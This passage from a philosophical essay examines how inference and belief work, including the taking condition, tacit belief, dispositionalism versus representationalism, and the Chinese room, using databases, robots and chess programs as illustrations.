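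A reasoner could meet the condition by believing that the premises support the conclusion, but would then have to get from that belief and the premises to the conclusion, which is the tortoise's problem again. Shea adds that such a belief seems too intellectual for ordinary reasoning, and looks for a position between requiring it and describing inference without any thought about the inference. Boghossian doesn't think taking requires an explicit representation. He suggests that it involves following a rule in a sense that can't be analysed further, and accepts that this may make reasoning as hard to explain scientifically as consciousness.

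Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious processes can't remove the regress if every inference has to meet the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies also rejects it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that it can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we think we gain by inference. He doesn't claim that the condition is incoherent.

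*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018) explains inference by rules built into the mind's architecture. If a person thinks "Bertha is a brown cow", the structure of that thought may trigger a rule that produces "Bertha is a cow". The same rule would take them from "This is a red house" to "This is a house". No inner sentence states the rule, so no further rule is needed to apply it, and there is no regress.

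They distinguish inference from association by how each can change. Someone who discovers that bananas are really red, and that pranksters have been painting them yellow, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. If the thoughts of bananas and yellow are only associated, learning the truth isn't enough, and the person has to experience one without the other until the link weakens. On this theory, beliefs and desires can't stop a built-in rule of inference from operating either. Only something at a lower level can, such as a limit on memory or a blow to the head. By contrast, a person may decide not to act on an instruction because the results would be bad.

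A person can follow a rule well while sincerely believing that it is a bad rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of a logician who argues that modus ponens, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", is invalid. If the rule is part of her architecture, she will keep using it to draw conclusions while rejecting it in print. They say that she appreciates the rule implicitly. Other people take their premises to support their conclusions in a richer sense, because they are disposed to think "p, therefore q".

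They use "built in" more broadly than this account does, requiring only that the rule would correctly describe what the system does whenever nothing at a lower level interferes. By that definition, even the chess program's early queen moves might follow a built-in rule, although the program has no mechanism for carrying it out. They don't count every such rule as a rule of inference, which must also depend on the logical structure of the thoughts involved.

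They also claim that a person who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" either uses the further thought that red things are coloured or is only making an association. ACT-R allows another possibility, because the trainee's compiled production responds to the drug and the child's age without using the instruction, yet it isn't an association that weakens when one thing appears without the other. Whether people have such rules is a question for experiments.

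### Do people infer without trying?

If modus ponens is built in, people should infer by it even when nobody has asked them to reason. Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, tested this with students in Milan. On each trial a student read a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds and tried to remember it. A digit then appeared for 50 milliseconds, with strings of random characters before and after it to hide it. The student then saw another digit and said whether it was odd or even. If the hidden digit was 3 and the student had inferred that there was an 8, the student should respond to an 8 a little faster.

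The researchers compared each kind of trial with others that had the same sentence and the same final digit but an irrelevant hidden digit, such as 5. They left out thirteen of the 54 students, who had remembered the sentences poorly. These are some of the results for the other 41:

| Sentence | Hidden digit | Final digit | Response compared with irrelevant digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 21 ms faster |
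| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 | 8 | 3 | 10 ms faster |
| If there is a 3 then there is not an 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 ms slower |
| If there is not a 3 then there is not an 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 ms slower |
| There is a 3 or there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 16 ms slower |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The digits 3, 8, 3 and 8 come in the same order in the first, third and fifth rows, so their order can't explain the result. The fourth row is also a valid inference, but a harder one. The researchers also tested another simple inference, from "there is not a 3 or there is an 8" and "there is a 3" to "there is an 8". They had expected either both this inference and modus ponens to be automatic or neither, but they found no effect for this one, which counts against theories on which both are automatic.

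None of the students reported seeing the hidden digit, but some may have glimpsed it. In a later experiment, Reverberi and colleagues told 43 students that it was there and asked them to name it. They were right 21% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Eighteen did no better than chance, yet earlier in the session they had been 14 milliseconds faster on the modus ponens trials. The researchers selected this small group by its low scores, so it could include a few people who saw more than their scores suggest. The difference between modus ponens and the other problems also fell just short of significance in this group. A fourth experiment, with new students, again found an effect of about 17 milliseconds for modus ponens, but none for "every 3 is together with an 8", which supports an equally valid inference.

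A faster response to 8 is doubtful evidence that anyone deduced "there is an 8". Salto (2026), in *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events*, argues that expecting the second half of a conditional can have the form of modus ponens without being a deduction. The word "if" may only prepare people for what comes after "then". The experiments also can't distinguish a rule built into the mind's architecture from one compiled through years of practice with "if", because both would be fast and effortless. Telling them apart would require testing whether the effect persists when people have good reason to resist the inference, or studying how it develops in children.

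### Obeying a rule and believing it

The trainee's memory might contain the instruction "Don't give tetracycline to children under eight", which the trainee can obey or disobey, and the statement "Tetracycline binds to growing teeth and bones", which can be true or false.

The belief and the instruction are useful in different ways. Believing that tetracycline binds to growing bone leads a children's doctor to avoid the drug, but it could also lead someone to think of a way to measure bone growth. Doctors who study bone disease sometimes give an adult patient tetracycline twice, some days apart, and later take a small sample of bone. Under ultraviolet light the drug shows up as two glowing lines, and the distance between them shows how fast the bone has been growing. A trainee who knows only the instruction not to give the drug to children couldn't work out this method from it, however reliably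 they obey it.

The grammar of a stored sentence doesn't reliably show whether it works as a rule or a belief. A pharmacist at one hospital may store the sentence "St Mary's forbids tetracycline for children under eight" to predict what colleagues there will do, and never act on the prohibition. This pharmacist has a belief about the rule but doesn't follow it. A planner might also treat "no child under eight gets tetracycline" as a command, although it looks like a description. The difference lies in how the system uses the sentence. It works as a rule if it only triggers an action, and as a belief if the system can combine it with different goals, draw conclusions from it and give it up when the evidence goes against it.

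Turing's child machine used both a sentence recording what its teacher had said and an order to do its homework, which it derived from that record. If the machine learned that the teacher had been joking, it could withdraw the order and keep the record. A machine that had only compiled the rule "when the teacher speaks, do homework" would have no such order to withdraw.

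## Can a machine believe what it has never stored?

The trainee pharmacist's belief about tetracycline was a sentence in memory, but most beliefs can't be stored that way. People believe that lions don't eat with knives and forks, or that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats (Dennett's version), without ever having thought about it. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) that there may be no end to such beliefs. In his example, Cynthia knows there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on, though neither a brain nor a memory chip has room for a separate sentence about every number. She would agree to any of these at once if asked, and would be surprised to find that one was false.

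### Core beliefs and their consequences

Defenders of the representational theory usually reply that people store only some of their beliefs. Hartry Field suggested in *Mental Representation* (1978) that we store a limited number of core beliefs and also believe their obvious consequences. Philosophers call these further beliefs tacit.

Suppose a machine stores the number of beer bottles as 4 and compares numbers with a 32-bit circuit. It can correctly answer yes to "Are there fewer than *n* bottles?" for every *n* from 5 to 4,294,967,295. If each of these answers expresses a belief, the machine has over four billion beliefs based on one stored number. A 64-bit circuit would give it over 18 quintillion without changing what is stored.

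Like Fodor's account of dispositional attitudes, Field's proposal weakens the theory by requiring only that a belief follow quickly from stored symbols. Schwitzgebel calls this a substantial retreat, because beliefs without symbols of their own turn out to be the normal ones. He imagines describing Cynthia's beer by nine features, such as brand, price and location, each with ten possible values. That allows a billion slightly different beliefs about the beer, and storing even 1% of them would take ten million representations.

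"Obvious" and "quickly" also need explaining. Here is a store of four sentences:

1. Leo is a lion.
2. If something is a lion, it has paws.
3. If something has paws, it doesn't use cutlery.
4. If something eats with a knife and fork, it uses cutlery.

An inference engine is a program that draws conclusions from stored sentences. The simplest engine below has only one rule, detachment, which goes from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". This is the step that Carroll's tortoise never took. Another engine also has modus tollens, which goes from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". In one round, an engine applies its rules once to all the stored sentences.

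| Engine | Leo has paws | Leo doesn't use cutlery | Leo doesn't eat with a knife and fork | No lion eats with a knife and fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment, one round | yes | no | no | no |
| Detachment, any number of rounds | yes | yes | no | no |
| Detachment and modus tollens, any number of rounds | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A complete system of logic, no time limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |

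All four engines have the same data, so any difference in what they tacitly believe comes from their programs. Kurt Konolige formalized this idea in his 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*. He represented a believer as a set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows from those sentences.

The third engine never produces the general sentence about lions, because its rules apply only to named individuals. But if someone adds "Elsa is a lion", it will conclude that Elsa doesn't eat with a knife and fork, and likewise for any other lion it is given. It is hard to say whether such a machine believes that no lion eats that way, or only draws this conclusion about each lion as it is named.

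The complete system has the opposite problem, because far too much follows. "Leo is a lion" implies "Leo is a lion or the moon is made of cheese", and any other sentence could come after "or". A machine that stores the basic laws of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them. Many websites rely for security on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The laws of arithmetic determine those primes, so the machine would already believe what they are, even if it could never work them out. An engine also has no general way to check whether it has a given belief of this kind. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every sentence of standard logic, whether it follows from others.

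Limiting the number of steps doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the rule for adding "or" gives infinitely many conclusions in one step. If the store also contains "Leo is not a lion", two steps are enough to prove anything. The first gives "Leo is a lion or the moon is made of cheese", and the second combines this with "Leo is not a lion" to give "the moon is made of cheese". An engineer therefore has to leave out some valid rules or restrict when the engine may use them.

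Practical engines also have a time limit. If an engine stops searching after two seconds, a faster processor will give it new tacit beliefs, even though nobody has changed its data or rules. This is odd but not clearly wrong, since practice at arithmetic also makes more things obvious to a person.

### Levesque's two kinds of belief

A believer is logically omniscient if they believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Every believer is logically omniscient in the standard formal model of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. In this model, a person believes whatever is true in every possible world that fits their beliefs. Logical truths hold in all possible worlds, so everyone in the model believes all of them.

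In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) wanted an account of belief better suited to what AI researchers call a knowledge base. His logic has two operators. B*p* means the agent explicitly believes p, and L*p* means p is implicit in the agent's beliefs, or follows logically from them.

Levesque modeled explicit belief with situations instead of possible worlds. Unlike a possible world, which makes each sentence either true or false, a situation can leave a sentence without a value or make it both true and false. An agent explicitly believes what is true in every situation that fits its beliefs. To find its implicit beliefs, we discard the situations that contradict themselves, fill the gaps in the others in every consistent way, and see what is true in all the resulting worlds.

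Suppose two situations fit a machine's beliefs:

| Sentence | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| p: Leo has paws | both true and false | true |
| q: Leo eats without cutlery | no value | true |
| r: The moon is full | no value | no value |

The machine explicitly believes p, since p is true in both situations. It also explicitly believes "if p then q", which in this logic means "not p, or q". The first situation makes "not p" true and the second makes q true. But the machine doesn't explicitly believe q, because q has no value in the first situation. It believes q only implicitly, since q is true in every world that fits the second situation. It also believes the logical truth "r or not r" only implicitly.

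The logic therefore blocks much of logical omniscience. An agent can explicitly believe "P" and "if P then Q" without explicitly believing "Q", can lack explicit belief in logical truths, and can hold contradictory beliefs without explicitly believing everything. The logic is also easier to compute with. If all the sentences are in a standard form made of "and", "or" and "not", the time needed to check whether explicitly believing one sentence implies explicitly believing another grows only with the product of their lengths.

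But an agent who explicitly believes p still explicitly believes "p or q" for every q, so a single explicit belief brings infinitely many others, and "explicit" in this logic can't mean "stored". The logic also implies that any agent who explicitly believes p and "if p then q" explicitly believes "either q, or p is both true and false". In the example, the machine explicitly believes this because the first situation makes the second half true and the second situation makes the first half true. This is a peculiar belief to attribute to a machine that ran out of its two seconds before concluding q.

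The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised a different problem in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. In 1700, William III of England believed that England could avoid war with France. Avoiding war implies avoiding nuclear war, but it sounds wrong to say he believed England could avoid nuclear war with France. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, proposes a logic that can handle such cases. Roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have explicit beliefs that involve it. For a machine, awareness might mean having a word for the concept in its inner language, but this would not determine which sentences made of familiar words it believes.

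### Already believing, or ready to believe

A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 4. Schwitzgebel thinks that until they do the sum, most people don't believe this about 112 and are only disposed to believe it.

He takes this distinction from Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). Someone with a dispositional belief already holds it, whereas someone with a disposition to believe hasn't formed the belief yet but would in the right circumstances. For example, someone talking excitedly may not notice that they are shouting. If a friend asks about it, the speaker will at once believe that they are shouting, but they didn't believe it a minute earlier.

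The distinction suggests that most people don't believe that 13652 divided by 4 is 3413 until they have worked it out, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as an example of something its author had always believed. The long division takes four steps, and a person can go wrong at any of them. The belief about lions is harder to classify, because people don't notice themselves working anything out.

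William Lycan, who thought of beliefs as stored representations, discussed these cases in his essay *Tacit Belief* (1986). One simple proposal is that a person tacitly believes whatever they would judge true if they considered it. This counts too much as belief, because considering a question can produce the belief for the first time, as it does with 112 and the shouting.

Mark Crimmins offered a different test in 1992. He proposed that someone tacitly believes something when it is as if they believed it explicitly. We can apply this to a machine by comparing it with a second machine that is the same except that it also stores the sentence. If both give the same answers and make the same plans equally fast, the first machine tacitly believes the sentence. By this test, a pocket calculator might tacitly believe the answer to 13652 ÷ 4, though a person usually wouldn't.

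The third engine in the table only partly passes the test. It treats individual lions as if it had stored the general sentence, but it doesn't answer a general question that way. Crimmins's account also shows why the chess program discussed earlier is a difficult case. The program played as if it had stored a line about its queen, so the attitude wasn't merely potential, but this was true only until a programmer changed how it counted moves.

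If acting as if one had stored a sentence is enough to believe it, why does a believer need stored sentences at all?

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists about belief say that a believer need not have stored what it believes. Ryle took this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he gave an example of someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Such a person tends to tell others so, agree when they say it, object when they deny it, and skate carefully. No single one of these tendencies is the belief, and a person might show only some of them.

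In Stalnaker's version, believing that p means being inclined to do things that would probably get one what one wants, provided that p and the rest of one's beliefs were true. He described a state of belief as a set of possible worlds, so he had to explain how people could fail to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. His answer was that a person may have several separate belief states, and that reasoning can consist in bringing them together.

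Schwitzgebel holds that a person believes something to the extent that they fit the stereotype of someone who believes it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, is disposed to go there when they want one, to be surprised if the shelf is empty, and to draw conclusions such as that they needn't go to the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the appeal of such views with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

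A traditional objection, and a serious one for purely behavioural definitions of belief, is that no particular behaviour goes with a belief. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. Schwitzgebel doesn't define belief purely by behaviour, and his stereotypes can mention other beliefs, desires and feelings.

*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) presents tacit belief as one of three problems for representationalists. Another is saying exactly which representation made Cynthia get up, since "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door" would explain it equally well. The third is that people often half believe things. A person may forget a name so gradually, over many years, that the belief never disappears at any one moment. Schwitzgebel adds that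 nobody has found evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and doubts that existing methods could detect one.

Some representationalists propose that people store maps, which avoids having to choose core sentences. A robot with a map of ten rooms can work out 45 distances between pairs of rooms, and none of these is more basic than the others. If a builder moves one room, a single change to the map corrects nine distances, whereas a robot that stored the distances as 45 sentences would have to correct nine of them. But a great deal also follows from a map, including facts about geometry that the robot may have no means of working out, so the question remains which of these consequences it believes.

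### The case from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, treat whether someone has stored a belief as an empirical question. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it from memory. If a person has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should be slower to judge the second. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that reaction times alone can't show whether a belief is stored. Recalling a password one hasn't used for a year may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than Presidents Bush, which few people have considered before.

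Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument is that representations explain facts about belief that dispositions don't. For example, people sorting cards are faster and make fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people given the second instruction are slower because their belief about the task contains two negations, so they have to translate "spade" before they can use it. A dispositionalist can report that the two groups are disposed to sort at different speeds, but this doesn't explain why.

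The experiment is good evidence that the form of a representation matters while someone is using it. But the sorters were acting on an instruction they had just received, so their performance doesn't show that they had a separate representation for each belief they weren't using, which is the question in the dispute about Cynthia's beer.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time and then asked them to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people paid only $1 reconciled the lie with their belief that they were good people by coming to believe that the task had been fun. In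 other studies, people rank albums, choose between two that they ranked about equally, and then rank them all again. They tend to rank the chosen album higher than before and the rejected one lower.

These results are less secure than they once seemed. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in dozens of laboratories, using a version in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more than people who are told to write the essay, but the replication didn't find this difference. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the album results could appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because the choice partly reveals which album a person already liked better.

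Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the sleeper effect, in which a claim that people rejected because of its source becomes more persuasive as they forget the source. They ask how a disposition could get stronger when nobody exercises it. This isn't a strong objection, since some dispositions do, as when rubber left in a drawer becomes more brittle. But a memory of the claim that has lost its connection to a memory of the source explains the effect better than a disposition that grew stronger.

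They also answer the problem of contradictions by proposing that people store beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street and a railway ran in different directions and also that they were parallel. If these beliefs were in different fragments, he could use each on different occasions without noticing the conflict or inferring from it something absurd, such as that the moon is made of cheese. They explain half-belief similarly. A mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, yet gets suspicious when he comes home with red eyes, believes both that he doesn't smoke it and that he does, and uses the two beliefs in different situations.

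Schwitzgebel can accept that representations help to produce all this behaviour, because dispositionalism doesn't say what the inner mechanism is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain the behaviour, a theory of what belief is should include them. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill 2023) also rejects Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism. But representations could explain a pattern of behaviour without matching, one for one, the beliefs that people ascribe on the basis of it. The psychological evidence for structured inner representations is much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of core beliefs.

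### Two engines at the zoo

The distinction between core and tacit beliefs is easier to test in a computer. Suppose two zoos have the same database, containing the four sentences about Leo. At the first zoo, the engine draws every conclusion its rules allow as soon as a keeper adds a sentence, and saves them. Programmers call this forward chaining. At the second, the engine saves no conclusions and searches for an answer only when a keeper asks a question, which programmers call backward chaining. If the engines have the same rules and enough time, they give the same answers.

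On the core view, "Leo has paws" is a core belief at the first zoo and a tacit one at the second (assuming a database can have beliefs at all). A follower of Audi might say the second database is only ready to form the belief. So far, a dispositionalist will see little difference between the two databases.

Then a keeper discovers that Leo is a parrot and deletes "Leo is a lion". The second database no longer returns "Leo has paws". The first still does because it saved that conclusion separately, unless its programmers made it record what each conclusion depends on. A dispositionalist can correctly say that the databases always differed in how they were disposed to respond to corrections. But to predict the difference before anyone deletes the sentence, an engineer needs to know what each machine has stored.

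Many databases also draw conclusions that don't follow logically from their contents. If a keeper asks whether the zoo has a tiger called Boris and there is no record of one, the database answers no. It treats anything it can't derive as false, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978 as the closed-world assumption. Adding a record of Boris removes this conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never invalidates an old conclusion. People may reason similarly about lions, by noticing that they have never heard of one using a fork. In that case the tacit belief depends partly on the absence of a sentence from the store, and Field's account would have to count more than logical consequences as beliefs.

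A dispositionalist would also consider what the database does besides answer questions about Leo. It can't be surprised to see him pick up a fork, and it has no plans that his eating habits could affect, so it fits very little of the pattern for believing that he doesn't use cutlery. If the same database controlled a robot that laid tables for the zoo's guests, and the robot left Leo's place without a knife and fork, the database would fit the pattern better, even though its contents hadn't changed.

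## Is a stored sentence enough for a belief?

The table-laying robot came closer to having a belief about Leo than the database did on its own, although both used the same stored sentences. A text file shows even more plainly that storing a sentence is not enough for believing it. If someone types "snow is white" into a file and saves it, the computer contains an explicit symbol that means snow is white, but nobody would say that the computer believes it. If storage were enough, the computer would also believe "snow is green" if another file contained that sentence, along with every sentence of every novel on the disk.

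Symbols that a machine actively uses may not be beliefs either. To multiply 7 by 3, a computer works in binary, where 7 is 111 and 3 is 11. It adds 111 to 1110 (111 shifted one place to the left) and gets 10101, which is 21. In the second column from the right, it adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The carried 1 is a symbol in the machine, and the next step depends on it, but it would be odd to call it one of the machine's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such steps to the work of subpersonal components, meaning parts of a person that do things the person doesn't do.

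The standard repair requires the whole system to stand in the right computational relation to the symbol. The representational theory always required a belief relation, so neither example refutes it. No part of the computer uses the text file as information about snow, and only the adding circuit uses the carried 1. Fodor also pointed out that the theory can allow explicit symbols that correspond to no attitude. But the repair depends heavily on what the right relation is, and the term "belief box" names that relation without explaining it.

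### One string in two lists

Suppose a caretaker robot works in a building where a door separates the hall from room 4. It keeps two lists:

| List A | List B |
|---|---|
| the door is shut | the parcel is in room 4 |
| the parcel is in the hall | |

Its control program has three rules:

1. When the sensors detect a change, correct list A.
2. If list B has lines that aren't in list A, find actions that would make them all true, starting from the situation in list A, and carry them out.
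3. When a line in list B also appears in list A, delete it from list B.

The robot opens the door and takes the parcel to room 4. Its sensors confirm the delivery, so it corrects list A and deletes the line from list B.

Now suppose that the door is open and that "the door is shut" is in list B instead of list A. The robot delivers the parcel and then shuts the door. The string has the same letters and the same meaning, but it now works like a desire. When the robot finds the door open, it deletes the string if it is in list A, but pushes the door shut if the string is in list B. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it.

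A programmer could also keep the original lists and swap the letters A and B throughout the control program. The robot would then go to room 4 to collect a parcel and take it to the hall, even though the parcel isn't in room 4. Every line in the unedited lists would have changed from a belief-like state to a desire-like one or the reverse.

Labeling the lists "Facts" and "Goals" would make no difference unless some part of the robot read the labels, and that part would need rules for using them. Another manufacturer could build the three rules into circuits. In a larger robot, dozens of routines might read list A for tasks such as planning routes, answering visitors and deciding when to recharge. "Treat list A as true" would then be only an emergent rule.

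This limits what follows from Fodor's distinction between rules and data structures. A data structure can supply the content of a machine's belief or desire, but the machine's rules determine which of the two it is. Someone who copied the robot's lists without its control program couldn't tell whether the robot believed the door was shut or was trying to shut it.

A record can also play a role that is neither belief nor desire. To count the moves that would follow 2.Qh5, the mobility program has to represent a board with the queen on h5. This record is more like a supposition, because the program doesn't take the queen to be there already and may never move it there.

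### Symbols that only one mechanism can use

People also seem to have states that carry information without being beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word "subdoxastic" for those that help to cause beliefs. One of his examples comes from experiments by Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to be in front of or behind the rest. People believed that it looked nearer or further away, but couldn't say why. Their visual systems had presumably registered the shift, although the people themselves had no belief about it.

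Stich thought that beliefs differ from such states in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", in that almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose someone believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, Chomsky is badly mistaken. If a linguist convinces them that the rule is part of the grammar, they will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the rule is merely stored in the mechanism that they use to understand speech, they won't. (Stich doubted that speakers do store such rules, but his point doesn't depend on it.)

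The caretaker robot might also have a state of this kind. Suppose it has two cameras, and its vision program stores the number 12 because the door appears 12 pixels further left in one image than in the other. The program uses this number to calculate that the door is two metres away, and writes the distance in list A. Someone then adds the line "if the difference is 12 pixels, Anna has won her bet" to list A. The planner can't read the vision program's memory, so the robot never concludes that Anna has won. If a programmer gives the planner access to that memory, the planner can use the number to reach this conclusion and many others, which makes the number more like a belief even though the number itself hasn't changed.

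Gilbert Harman had argued for a much wider use of "belief". He held that people infer distances from the stimulation of their retinas and that the premises of an inference are beliefs, so retinal stimulations must be beliefs. Stich agreed that perception probably involves something like inference, but concluded that not all premises are beliefs. He pointed out that Harman had trouble saying what the perceiver believed, since most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman suggested that the content of these beliefs might be impossible to put into words. Stich avoided this problem by holding that a state can represent that a dot has shifted without the person believing it.

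Some cases are less clear. Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one of which he had altered to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but usually couldn't identify any difference. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Stich thought the question would then have produced a new belief, whereas asking someone their mother's maiden name brings an old belief to mind. This seems right, because before the question the information about her pupils could affect little besides how attractive she looked.

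### Otto's notebook

If a symbol's role makes it a belief, it may not matter where the symbol is. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) test this by imagining two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he consulted his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory.

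Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto inside his skin but has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook. He goes to 51st Street, and they say he believes that the museum is there. The only physical difference that explains why his belief differs from Otto's is in the notebooks.

One could say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that this would add beliefs about the notebook to the explanation of almost everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's trip by her beliefs about her memory. They count what is in the notebook as belief only because it meets certain conditions. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though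 they aren't sure that belief requires this. If belief did require it, the caretaker robot couldn't believe anything that its makers had put in list A at the factory.

Gertler regards Clark and Chalmers's claim about beliefs as more contentious than their earlier claim that a calculator can be part of someone's cognitive processing. One objection is that Otto might lose the notebook, but Inga might also get too drunk to remember the address, and she wouldn't have stopped believing it. Another objection is that Otto has to see the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and that this hardly stops them from being memories.

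The notebook does less well on Stich's test of inferential integration. If Inga hears on the radio that 53rd Street has flooded, she may realise at once that the museum will be hard to reach. Otto may hear the same news and have no reason to look up the museum, and his entries can't combine with each other or with the news while the notebook is closed. Clark and Chalmers could reply that Inga sometimes misses connections too, and they accept that there may be no definite answer in intermediate cases. Still, the news can remind Inga of the museum, whereas Otto would have to think of looking it up. His entry resembles a belief when he already has a question about the museum, but much less when other information ought to raise the question.

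A computer needn't have this limitation. Its planner could search a list on a distant server for every line that mentions 53rd Street, as easily as one in its own memory. (Language models that keep notes in text files raise the question again.)

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle held that no role a program could give to symbols would be enough for a belief. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger was burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. This wasn't stated in the story, but the program could infer it from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

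Searle imagined doing the program's job in Chinese, which he couldn't read. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing about restaurants, another that tells a story, and a third that asks questions about it. Instructions in English tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer can understand Chinese merely by running a program, since it would have nothing he lacks in the room.

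Searle's Chinese room has explicit rules, an interpreter who reads them, and data structures that help produce the right answers. If these were enough for belief, something in the room would believe that the man in the story hadn't eaten his hamburger.

The systems reply, as Searle called it, holds that the whole system, including Searle, the instructions and the paper, understands Chinese. This fits the standard repair to the view that a stored sentence is enough for a belief, which requires a relation between the symbol and the whole system. Searle only carries out the instructions, as a processor chip does, and nobody expects the chip to believe what is in list A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a forerunner of the room, a chess program Turing wrote about in 1948 that a person could carry out on paper. That person could produce good moves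 without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the symbols had anything to do with a game.

Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and all the symbols and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But one system can contain another without having its beliefs. An office computer could run a program that imitates the caretaker robot, including list A. The line "the door is shut" would be in the office computer's memory, but its diary program couldn't use it. Likewise, Searle couldn't combine the Chinese sentences in his memory with what he knows about burnt food. This explains why he doesn't have the belief, but it doesn't show whether a second believer in his head has it.

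Searle found the idea of a second believer absurd. He said the same reasoning would make his stomach a believer, because one can describe digestion as information processing too. The comparison is weak, because a stomach has nothing like a record of a story that it uses to answer questions. David Cole suggested a better reason to distrust the intuition behind the room. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons might think it incredible that together they understood English, and they would be wrong. Searle was right, though, that his opponents can't assume that correct answers show understanding, because that is what he disputes.

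Another reply is to simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The program's explicit symbols would then record events such as "neuron 4,017 fires", and none of them need mean anything about hamburgers. If this machine had beliefs about the story, it would be a counterexample to the claim that beliefs need symbols of their own, unless the simulated neurons formed such symbols. Searle said the machine would have no such beliefs. He imagined replacing the simulated neurons with water pipes and a man who turns the taps, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He accepted that a machine made of something other than neurons might have that power, but he didn't explain how to tell which machines do.

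### What makes the string about the door?

The robot reply adds a camera and limbs to Searle's room. Searle answered that some of his Chinese symbols could then come from the camera and others could move the legs without his knowing it. He added that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, because they also require causal connections with the world. A defender of the representational theory can accept that, because the theory requires the inner symbol to mean something. The causal connections might help to give it a meaning whether or not Searle knows about them.

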